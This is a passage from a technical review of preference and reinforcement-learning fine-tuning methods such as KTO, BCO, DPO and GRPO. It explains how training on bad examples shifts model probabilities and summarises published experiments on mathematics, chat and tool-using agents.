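where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. If only one attempt in eleven succeeds, there are ten failures per success, and λ_D should be between 10 and 15 when λ_U is 1. When the ratio is exactly 1, the formula for the combined push changes sign at the overall success rate of the data. KTO then favours whatever does better than average and discourages whatever does worse, much like a policy gradient with an average-reward baseline. In the second lever game the average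 is 90%, so the 80% lever gets a downward push and the model learns to avoid it.

However, this average covers the whole dataset, and tasks differ in difficulty. If the overall success rate is 60% and the best approach to one hard task works 20% of the time, balanced KTO trains the model away from that approach on average. DPO avoids this because it compares outputs only within a task. A developer using KTO can get a similar effect by keeping the ratio of good to bad examples similar across tasks, as far as the available attempts allow.

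The recommended range comes from experiments and is not a rule. A ratio of 4 to 3 worked best for chat data from three human-labelled collections, while 1 to 1 worked best for UltraFeedback, a large set of replies rated by a language model. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving bad examples more weight when avoiding harm matters most, as with toxic text. An agent that can issue refunds might be another case. A poor choice can greatly reduce performance. Halving λ_D on balanced data cut the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6% to 30.5%.

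### The 2024 experiments

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on chat and general benchmarks, with no tool use. Their main comparison used seven models from two families, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7 to 30 billion), trained on three public collections of human preferences. For KTO, they split each preference pair into two separate examples, one good and one bad. GPT-4 then judged whether a model's reply was better than the reply SFT would have used as its target.

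After SFT, KTO was about as good as DPO at every model size. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but the two methods did not differ significantly on Pythia. The 13- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT followed by KTO. DPO without SFT produced much longer replies, some of which rambled into invented conversations.

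Before introducing KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared SFT with four other methods on the same models, including DPO and a simple method that rewarded good outputs with +1 and bad ones with −1. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, these methods gave "virtually no gains over SFT alone". So when KTO matches DPO on a small model in this experiment, it matches a method that had gained little from the bad examples.

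In the paper's best-known result, Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama-7B, kept all the undesirable ones, and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set. This shows that KTO works without pairs and with a severe imbalance between desirable and undesirable examples. It is weaker evidence that bad examples can replace good ones, because DPO is a weak baseline at this model size.

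Other 7-billion-parameter models gained more. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Zephyr-β-SFT, which had been through SFT on a different dataset, for one pass over UltraFeedback:

| Training | GSM8K (school maths problems) | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA (questions in several languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 |

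The last row comes from a run that kept only the good or the bad output for each prompt. This halved the data and left no pairs, but most of the gain on mathematics remained. In a similar test on Mistral-7B with the OpenAssistant conversations, keeping one output per prompt removed 72% of the data, and KTO still did better than DPO. When KTO was trained on all the data, human judges preferred its replies to the original target replies in 72.9% of 214 comparisons. The figure for DPO was 62.1%, also over 214 comparisons.

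These comparisons show that KTO can outperform DPO, but both methods used bad examples. Measuring what those examples contributed would require removing them and changing nothing else. Ethayarajh and colleagues did train KTO on desirable examples alone, and it averaged 31.1 over six benchmarks, against 29.7 for SFT on the same data. With β at 0.01, the two were practically equal. This suggests that the KTO loss has little advantage over SFT without bad examples. But the SFT model in this test scored 1.0% on GSM8K, compared with 39.0% in the table above, so subtracting these results from those in the table would not isolate the effect of the bad examples.

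*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* bases its advice on the way KTO weights examples. The paper recommends KTO when feedback comes as single good or bad labels, especially if one label is much more common. For paired data, it says DPO should do better if the preferences are clean and consistent, and KTO if they are noisy or contradictory. It proves KTO's advantage in one case of contradictory preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer one reply, 40% prefer the other, and β is 0.1. If the reference model favours the minority's reply by more than about 58 to 1, the model that minimises the DPO loss still favours that reply. With equal weights on good and bad examples, KTO pushes towards the majority's reply whatever the reference model favoured.

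Labels from a program that checks tool use fit the first part of this advice well, because each one rates a single output, good and bad labels are often unbalanced, and some are wrong. Only later experiments can show whether KTO then improves function calls or long agent tasks.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

The main alternative for single labels is Binary Classifier Optimization, or BCO, which Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, derived from DPO without any psychology. They treat the log-ratio as the score of a classifier that has to tell good outputs from bad ones:

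good output: −log σ(β · (r − δ))

bad output: −log σ(β · (δ − r))

If a good and a bad output happen to answer the same prompt, the sum of their two losses is always larger than the DPO loss on the pair. To see why, let a and b be the scaled scores β · (r − δ) of the good and the bad output. The BCO losses add up to the logarithm of

(1 + e⁻ᵃ)(1 + eᵇ) = 1 + e^(b−a) + e⁻ᵃ + eᵇ

and the DPO loss is the logarithm of the first two terms alone. Reducing the BCO loss therefore pushes down an upper bound on the DPO loss, even though the training data need not contain pairs. The two extra terms are smallest when δ lies halfway between the two log-ratios, so BCO sets δ halfway between the average log-ratio of the good examples and that of the bad ones, and smooths it over time.

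With the logarithm, a bad output gets a weight of β · s instead of KTO's β · s(1 − s). With the reference point at 2 as before, the bad output at +50 now gets 0.099, over a hundred times its weight under KTO, while the one at −30 still gets 0.004. BCO therefore keeps training the model against errors that persist and nearly stops once the model has learned to avoid them, but it lacks KTO's protection against wrong labels.

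Jung and colleagues also object to KTO's reference point. The average log-ratio of the training outputs normally becomes negative as the model moves away from the reference model, but KTO's estimate cannot go below zero. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate fell to zero early and stayed there. KTO models generally remained closer to the reference model than DPO and BCO models. Ethayarajh and colleagues had predicted an estimate near zero after SFT on the same good examples, which is how Jung and colleagues prepared their models.

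On two datasets of paired preferences, BCO performed about as well as DPO, and KTO was usually somewhat worse. Jung and colleagues then used HelpSteer2, in which people had rated individual replies for helpfulness, and labelled the top ratings good and the rest bad. Results on two chat benchmarks, in which a judge model compares replies, were:

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
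|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.9 | 26.9 |
| with DPO | 26.0 | 29.5 |
| with KTO | 23.4 | 27.8 |
| with BCO | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.4 | 47.7 |
| with DPO | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| with KTO | 28.3 | 47.8 |
| with BCO | 30.5 | 50.6 |

The Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about two points either way, so BCO's lead over DPO is uncertain. All three methods slightly lowered Qwen's AlpacaEval score.

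Jung and colleagues may not have given KTO a fair test. They used the same learning rate for every method, 5 × 10⁻⁷ in most experiments, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at ten times that. For HelpSteer2, where 61% of the labels were bad, Jung and colleagues report raising the weight on bad examples to 1.58. Unless this is a reporting error, it made the imbalance worse and went against the advice for KTO.

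The two papers also report different results for logarithmic losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues tried a logarithmic version of KTO on Zephyr, and its GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. Jung and colleagues found that a logarithmic loss with δ fixed at zero performed much like KTO, and that moving δ to the midpoint brought most of the improvement. The results suggest that the reference point matters at least as much as the shape of the curve, and that neither shape is best for every dataset.

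Ma and colleagues point out that when labels are unbalanced, averaging over all the examples in a batch lets the reference point drift towards the more common label. If good outputs average +10 and bad ones −10, a balanced batch gives a reference point of zero, but a batch with nine bad outputs for each good one gives −8. To remove this drift, they keep a separate running average for each label and use the point halfway between them.

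### Moving the reference model

KTO as published in 2024 compares the model with a fixed copy and usually trains on outputs collected in advance. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) revised both KTO and DPO to include the part of prospect theory that the original KTO had left out, people's tendency to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes and underestimate the chance of ordinary ones. The researchers argue that training data should reflect this distorted view of what the model is likely to write, and that fresh samples from the model come closer to it than old outputs do.

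In practice they make two changes. Every few steps, they replace the reference model with the trained model from one step earlier. They also clip each token's log-ratio to a fixed range before it enters the loss, so a token outside the range contributes nothing to the gradient. Their usual range, −1.5 to 1.5, allows a token's probability to grow or shrink by a factor of about 4.5 relative to the latest reference model.

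Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions. With the original losses, training on fresh outputs from the model gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times higher than training on outputs collected in advance from other models. With the two changes, the pre-collected outputs did about as well as the fresh ones, with both KTO and DPO. Updating the reference model accounted for most of the improvement. The pre-collected outputs still had to be reasonably likely under the starting model. Training on the quarter with the lowest average token probability gave clearly worse results. Liu and colleagues also tested mathematics, but only with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and training collapsed when they updated the reference model at every step.

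In an experiment with the version of KTO that samples fresh outputs, eight replies were drawn per prompt, and the best and worst were kept and labelled good and bad. This worked better than labelling replies by whether their scores passed a fixed threshold. One possible reason is that each prompt supplies one example of each kind, so hard prompts do not add mostly bad examples.

A moving reference model also changes how training treats persistent errors. If an output's log-ratio against the original model has reached +50, its log-ratio against a copy only a few steps old is near zero, so its weight returns to nearly 0.025. The bad label can then continue to lower the output's probability. Wrong labels regain their influence in the same way, and the total push against an output is no longer limited as it is with a fixed reference model.

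## What happens when training lowers the probability of a bad answer

Probabilities add up to one, so when training on a bad example makes an output less likely, other outputs must become more likely. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer chooses which output becomes more likely by giving the model a successful attempt to imitate. A bad label only identifies an output to avoid, so where the probability goes depends largely on how likely the model already considered the alternatives. Researchers call the part of a training update that lowers an output's probability the negative gradient.

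### Where the probability goes

The softmax function turns the model's score z for each token into a probability:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Let k be a token in a bad output. The derivative of log pₖ is 1 − pₖ with respect to token k's own score and −pᵢ with respect to the score of any other token i. A step of size η against token k therefore changes the scores as follows:

token k: −η · (1 − pₖ)

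any other token i: +η · pᵢ

A training step that lowers a token's probability is an imitation step with the signs reversed. It raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely alternative gains the most. The step gets stronger as the token it lowers becomes rarer, whereas an imitation step weakens as its target becomes more likely.

Suppose the model is filling in a booking date and gives the wrong date a probability of 0.50, the right date 0.30, and two other dates 0.15 and 0.05. A step of size 1 (much larger than a normal training step) lowers the wrong date's score by 0.50 and raises the others by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The wrong date's probability drops to 0.32 and the right date's rises to 0.43, which makes the right date the most likely answer.

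Now suppose the penalised date has a probability of only 0.01, while a different wrong date has 0.90 and the right date 0.09. The same step lowers the penalised date's score by 0.99, and raises the other wrong date's score by 0.90 and the right date's by 0.09. Because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, the right date's probability falls to 0.04 even though its score has gone up, and the other wrong date's probability rises to 0.96. A second step lowers the right date's probability to below 0.02.

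For small steps there is a simple rule. Token i gains probability if

pᵢ > Σⱼ pⱼ² − pₖ

When the model makes the penalised error half of the time, the right-hand side is negative and every alternative gains probability. For the rare error, the right-hand side is about 0.81, and only the favoured error has a probability above that, so only it gains. The sum of squares can't exceed the largest single probability, so a small step that lowers the probability of the model's most likely token never makes an alternative less likely.

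Developers usually train on good examples as well. If a good and a bad example cover the same point in the text with equal weight, the pᵢ terms cancel. The right date's score rises by 1, the penalised date's falls by 1, and the rest stay where they are. The right date's probability then changes like this:

| Probability of the penalised error | Right date before | Step against the error | Step towards the right date | Both steps together |
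|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Bad examples help most when they are errors the model actually makes. A bad example of the common error adds to the good example's benefit, but one of the rare error cancels more than half of that benefit.

Sampling attempts from the current model avoids much of this problem. An error with a probability of 0.01 appears about once in a hundred attempts, so the average push against it is a hundredth as strong, and the right date in the second row would stay at about 0.09. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the update in this averaged form and warns that the most likely alternative still gets most of the freed probability, while less common but valid approaches get almost none.

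Penalising a common error can also go wrong if the model's next most likely response is bad too. In attempt C from the flight example, the model invents a booking reference. If its next most likely response is to invent a different one, labelling the attempt as bad mostly makes that response more likely. The model needs a good example to learn to ask the customer.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this movement of probability towards the model's most likely output the squeezing effect. They proved that, for a simple classifier, a training step penalising one class always raises the probability of the most likely other class. In a simulation with 50 classes, penalising the top class moved its probability to three other likely classes. When they penalised a class with a probability of about 0.00001, the top class gained probability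 and even those three lost it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced these simulations.

Ren and Sutherland then looked for the effect in language models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. They ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs collected in advance, and tracked the probability of the good answers, the bad answers, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. All of these became less likely as training went on. To find where the probability had gone, they took the token that the model currently rated most likely at every position in each good answer. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the good answers from −130 to −90.

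The most probable tokens don't necessarily form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the squeezing effect helps explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after this kind of training. They also found that probabilities fell faster when the model had more SFT before DPO. SFT concentrates the model's distribution and makes the bad answers rarer, and according to the arithmetic, these conditions should lead to more squeezing.

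If the trouble comes from penalising unlikely answers, making those answers more likely beforehand should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this on a 1.8-billion-parameter model by including the bad answers in SFT and then running DPO as usual. Before DPO, judge models preferred the usual procedure's replies slightly more often. After two passes of DPO, GPT-3.5 preferred the new procedure's replies in 65% of comparisons and Claude 3 Haiku in 52%. After four passes, the figures were 69% and 60%. The size of the benefit therefore depends a lot on the judge. The result supports the explanation, but it comes from one small model and one chat dataset. Training an agent with access to real bookings to imitate bad calls first would also be uncomfortable.

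### When the good answer loses probability

DPO's loss can fall while the good answer becomes less likely, as long as the bad answer's probability falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) and produced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of that probability moved to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of it moved to other spellings of the same word, which is harmless.

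The arithmetic above does not predict this, because it assumes that each token's score moves independently. In a real model, all the scores come from one internal state, a long list of numbers. Each token has its own list, and its score depends on how well that list matches the state. Training on a pair moves the state along the difference between the two tokens' lists. As a simplified example, suppose the state and each token's list were single numbers for agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2, and a token's score were its number times the state. Training towards "No" and away from "Never" then moves the state by +1, which changes the score of "Never" by −3, "No" by −2 and "Yes" by +2. "No" has gained on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" has gained on both.

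*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) analysed another problem with longer answers. It showed that when a good and a bad answer differ in only one token, DPO lowers the probability of the good answer's tokens after that point. For example, two booking calls might differ only in the date and end with the same flight number. The model might give a token of that number a probability of 0.9 after the right date and 0.7 after the wrong one. The good example raises the token's score by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the bad example lowers it by 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the model's internal state is nearly the same in both calls, training makes the correct flight number less likely overall. This is a serious concern for function calling, where a good and a bad call often differ in one argument.

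Razin and colleagues found that, in ordinary chat data, their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score predicts displacement better than the number of differing tokens does. To compute the score, they sum the model's internal states over each answer, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the good answer's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback with different scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the good answers fell, and in the groups with low scores it rose. The number of edits between the answers showed no such pattern. However, chat replies are rarely near-copies of each other, so this result does not rule out Pal and colleagues' explanation for function calls.

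Displacement can reverse the intended effect of training. Razin and colleagues had two models write pairs of replies to unsafe requests, then used DPO to train each model on its own pairs to prefer refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. In over 70% of the pairs both replies were refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of a similar one. Sampling bad examples from the model being trained therefore isn't enough to prevent displacement if the good and bad examples are too alike.

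These experiments used 2024 models, but later work has found the same problem. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports that after one pass over 92,900 pairs of summaries, a significant share of the good ones had become much less likely. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces much of the loss to a few tokens whose probability drops sharply. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. In tasks where only a few answers are correct, including most function calls, probability that leaves a correct answer will usually end up on a wrong one.

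### The same problem in tool use

The best evidence on tool-using agents comes from reinforcement learning. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions by calling a search engine. The training method, GRPO, samples several attempts at each question and gives those with below-average rewards a negative weight. Every action in an attempt gets the same weight.

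In one training run, the probability of correct trajectories barely changed at first, then declined from about step 60 even though rewards were still rising. After step 120, the probability dropped sharply and training collapsed. Deng and colleagues tried GRPO on four models, and training collapsed within 300 steps on all of them.

Failed attempts often began well. By step 140, about 60% of wrong attempts opened with a search that returned the same documents as a correct attempt's search. A negative weight on the whole attempt therefore penalised a good first search, just as a bad label on attempt B would penalise its correct lookup. The probability of the first action fell faster than that of the second, and eventually the models produced nonsense. Deng and colleagues' analysis combines the two earlier explanations, with wrong attempts doing the most damage when the model assigns them low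 probability and its internal states for them resemble those for correct attempts.

In the squeezing effect, a single training step on a bad example moves probability towards the model's currently most likely output. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, corrected the conclusion people had drawn from this, that bad examples also steer the model towards that output over a whole training run. To test this, they collected the fully trained model's answers to new prompts, then measured at earlier checkpoints whether the gradient from the bad examples pointed towards or away from those answers.

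Bad examples steered the model when it trained on them alone. In DPO, they pushed the model towards its final answers only late in training, and only for prompts from a different dataset. When Wang and colleagues trained Gemma4-E4B on function calls with GRPO, the bad examples mostly pushed the model away from its final answers and the good ones pushed it towards them. Wang and colleagues think this may keep the model exploring alternatives. Removing the bad examples' part of the DPO update early in training lowered win rates, so their push was useful even when it was away from the final answers. The measurement covers only the final answers and does not show whether correct answers lost probability during training.

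### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term for the good answer to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss − λ · log p_θ(y_w | x)

The loss now rises if the good answer becomes less likely. The push towards each of its tokens also grows as the token's probability p falls, because it is proportional to 1 − p. The drawback is that the model is partly trained to copy one particular answer. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tried values of λ from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best chat results at 0.03. At 0.5, the SFT term was as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores raised refusals further, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more than 15%.

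Pal and colleagues' remedy, DPO-Positive, acts only when the good answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. Using the log-ratios from the previous section, its loss is

−log σ(β · [r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − λ · max(0, −r(x, y_w))])

When the good answer's log-ratio is zero or higher, the penalty in the last term is zero, so the loss is the same as DPO's. When the log-ratio is below zero, the push towards the good answer is 1 + λ times as strong as the push against the bad one. Pal and colleagues used values of λ as high as 50. At 50, the update is almost pure imitation whenever the penalty is active, so the bad example contributes little. The penalty stops once the good answer is back to its original probability, which may be low if the model rarely solved the task to begin with.

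Limiting drift from the reference model slows the loss of good behaviour, but an ordinary limit also preserves the errors that training should remove. Deng and colleagues therefore penalise only drops in probability since the previous version of the model. The penalty applies only to attempts with at least average reward, and only if the action as a whole has become less likely. A weight of 0.2 prevented the collapse, while a weight of 0.01 delayed it by about 20 steps. Average accuracy over seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% to 48.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 39.6% to 48.3% for its instruction-tuned version. The lower figures are from an earlier paper's best checkpoints before collapse, so the gain is not just from avoiding collapse. On the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which tended to search only once, the penalty raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.0%. Relaxing it for the final answer,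 to encourage more searching, brought accuracy to 44.0%.

Developers can also give bad examples less weight, but doing so uniformly weakens the useful corrections too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a more selective method for mathematics. Before each update, the method estimates which tokens in a failed solution resemble tokens in the correct ones, and removes the penalty from those. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 41.1% to 41.9% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 33.9% to 36.3% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The gains are small, and some of the benchmarks have few problems. Removing the failed solutions altogether lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 39.8%.

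The best weight for bad examples may also change during training. Wang and colleagues tested schedules that decreased or increased this weight over time, and these beat standard GRPO on function calling and on τ²-bench's retail tasks, averaged over three runs. Some of the schedules for GRPO increased the weight, so a lower weight is not always better.

### What this means for KTO

KTO uses the same softmax as DPO, so labelling an answer bad also moves probability towards the most probable alternative. It also initially pushes rare and common errors down equally hard, so if the developer includes both equally often, KTO does not avoid the harmful case in the arithmetic above.

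KTO can also be more prone than DPO to the side effects of lowering a bad answer's probability, because it does not need pairs. If every attempt at a task failed, KTO can still train on those attempts, but it has no good example of the same task to make more likely. Good examples from other tasks may help, but only as far as the model generalises from them. Similar good and bad trajectories can also interfere with each other, as they do in DPO.

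KTO's separate terms for good and bad answers lessen likelihood displacement. Suppose the good answer's log-ratio has fallen to −5 and the bad answer's to −25, with β at 0.1 and KTO's reference point at zero. Because the gap between them is 20, DPO gives both answers a weight of only 0.012. KTO gives the good answer 0.023, close to its maximum of 0.025, and the bad one 0.007, so it pushes the good answer up more than three times as hard as it pushes the bad one down. The developer can shift this balance further with the two weights that Ethayarajh and colleagues built into the loss.

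This protection is lost if the good answer's log-ratio falls to around −50, because KTO then gives the answer almost no weight. In a long trajectory, small changes to each token can add up to a drop this large. For example, if 500 tokens each become 10% less likely, the log-ratio is about −53. An added SFT term would still push the answer's probability up. KTO's weight on bad trajectories fades in the same way, which limits the squeezing they cause as long as the reference model stays fixed.

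These comparisons follow from the formulas. Razin and colleagues did not test KTO for likelihood displacement and left it to future work.

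## Experiments that separate the effect of successes from that of failures

To find out what failures add, a researcher can train one copy of a model on its successful attempts, a second on its failed ones and a third on both, and keep everything else the same. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answer and the model can easily make many attempts. The results may not hold for tool-using agents on tasks such as booking a flight, where the checker is less reliable, most of a failed attempt may be correct, and the agent usually gets only one try. They therefore need testing on such agents before a developer relies on them.

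### Group Relative Policy Optimization

Most of these experiments use online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps making new attempts as it trains. The usual method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Deng and colleagues used for their search agents. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then gives attempt i the weight

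Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

and applies it to every token in the attempt. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a weight of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If six succeed, each success gets +0.58 and each failure −1.73, so a failure counts most on problems the model usually solves. If all eight attempts have the same result, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

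Developers usually make several updates with each batch, so after the first update, the attempts come from a slightly older version of the model. To correct for this, GRPO multiplies each token's update by the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. GRPO stops raising a token's probability once this ratio exceeds a limit such as 1.2, and stops lowering it once the ratio falls below a limit such as 0.8.

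### Accuracy on one attempt and on many

Zhu, Xia and colleagues ran the most direct comparison in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset, with eight attempts per problem. They trained one copy of the model only on its correct attempts, another only on its incorrect ones, and others on both, including one with GRPO.

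Their main measure was pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. They made n = 256 attempts at each problem, counted the number c that were correct, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random are all wrong.

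| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, with successes at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

With a single attempt per problem, all four kinds of training gave similar results. The copy trained only on failures came within a point of GRPO, although no update pushed it towards a correct answer. With 256 attempts, the copy trained only on successes solved fewer problems than the untrained model. The AIME results show the same pattern but are less certain, because each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. The GRPO run also included a penalty for drifting from the original model, while the successes-only and failures-only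 runs did not, so those two runs can be compared more directly with each other than with GRPO.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains that pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls because training makes the model almost certain to solve some problems and less likely to solve others. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time. Averaged over the two problems, its pass@1 is 26% and its pass@256 is over 99%. If training changes the two rates to 90% and 0.1%, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 61%.

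The same distinction helps to reconcile these results with those of Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They tested RAFT, which repeatedly samples attempts and fine-tunes on the successes, and RAFT++, which adds GRPO's probability ratio and limits. They also tested REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks:

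| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT (successes only) | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ (successes only) | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE (both) | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO (both) | 56.3 | 28.4 |

Training on successes alone came within a point of GRPO on both models. But these figures are averages over single attempts. Zhu and colleagues also found little difference on that measure, and it would not detect a loss of variety.

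### Why training on successes reduces variety

Zhu and colleagues explain the loss of variety with the softmax arithmetic from the previous section. Imitating one correct solution takes probability from other correct solutions, while penalising an incorrect solution raises the scores of those correct solutions.

There is a complication, because for fresh attempts the two kinds of training have the same effect on average. With rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the model trains only on successes. Subtracting 1 from both rewards gives 0 and −1, so the model trains only on failures. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to one. (Averaging each update over the length of the answer, as many implementations do, makes this only approximate.)

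Suppose a model can answer a problem in three ways: a common correct solution with probability 0.49, a rare correct one with probability 0.01, and an incorrect one with probability 0.50. The average change in the rare solution's score, per attempt and for a step of size 1, is

successes only: 0.01 × 0.99 − 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.005

failures only: 0.50 × 0.01 = 0.005

The averages are equal, but training on successes is much noisier. The rare solution is missing from about 92% of groups of eight attempts, and its score falls in nearly all of those groups. Its score rises only when the solution appears, and then by a large amount. A run of bad luck can make the solution so rare that the model never samples it again. Training on failures raises the solution's score a little each time the model makes the mistake, whether or not the solution appears.

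Training on failures also stops once all eight attempts at a problem are correct, because there is nothing left to penalise. Training on successes, however, continues to favour whichever correct solutions the model happened to write.

Measurements of entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options, fit this account. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, entropy fell quickly with successes alone, stayed close to its original level with failures alone, and fell more gradually with GRPO. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 rounds, then slowed as its entropy levelled off at a low value, and GRPO overtook it. When they raised the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, which lets rare tokens gain more probability from each batch, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ improved for longer.

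Training on failures depends on the model already having good alternatives to its errors. Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its long-reasoning mode turned off. Training on failures alone raised its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, about the same as GRPO (93.9%) and close to the model's reasoning mode (94.5%). Training on successes alone did not improve accuracy. Penalising errors was enough because the model could already solve these problems.

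### Adding failures to a supervised loss

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, took SFT on successes and added a term for failures. Their method, negative-aware fine-tuning, starts from the fact that a model's attempts are a mixture of successes and failures. If q is the model's success rate on a problem, then

p_old(y) = q · p⁺(y) + (1 − q) · p⁻(y)

where p_old is the model that made the attempts, p⁺ is the distribution of its successes and p⁻ that of its failures. SFT on successes trains a model p_θ to match p⁺. Putting p_θ in place of p⁺ and rearranging gives a matching estimate of p⁻, which Chen and colleagues fit to the failed attempts. With R = p_θ(y)/p_old(y), the losses are

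success: −log R

failure: −log[(1 − q · R) / (1 − q)]

At the first update, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of −q/(1 − q), where q is the model's success rate on the problem. If the model solves the problem 75% of the time, each failure counts three times as much as a success. At 25%, each failure counts a third as much. In both cases, the total weights on failures and successes are equal in size. Chen and colleagues also give harder problems more weight, and with one choice of weights the first update is identical to GRPO's.

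Given unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training on the failures alone would provably produce exactly the distribution p⁺ that SFT on successes aims for. In principle, knowing all of the model's failures and its success rate is therefore as good as knowing all of its successes. In practice, a developer has only a few attempts per problem, and the failures supply information that the few successes do not.

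Chen and colleagues measured the benefit on six mathematics benchmarks, using the same training problems and general settings for each method. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| SFT on successes, repeated | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| With the failure term added | 51.7 | 59.2 |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |

This is close to the ideal test for supervised training, because the two middle rows differ mainly in whether the model learns from failures. Adding failures raised the smaller model's score by 3.4 points and the larger one's by 6.4. Successes still accounted for most of the improvement, about 80% on the larger model. The two models differ in how much mathematics they had been trained on as well as in size, so the comparison does not establish Chen and colleagues' suggestion that failures matter more as models grow.

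Penalising failures too strongly reduced the benefit. The failure loss grows steeply if a wrong answer becomes more likely during training, and accuracy was lower when Chen and colleagues allowed this growth. Their default setting caps the push against a failure at its initial strength.

Training on some failures did more harm than good. Xiong and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with REINFORCE, leaving out different groups of attempts. Removing problems on which every attempt had failed gave the largest improvement, while removing those on which every attempt had succeeded helped little. GRPO automatically excludes both kinds of problem, and Xiong and colleagues attribute most of its advantage over REINFORCE to this. With both kinds removed, REINFORCE scored 56.4 on Qwen and 28.5 on Llama, about the same as GRPO.

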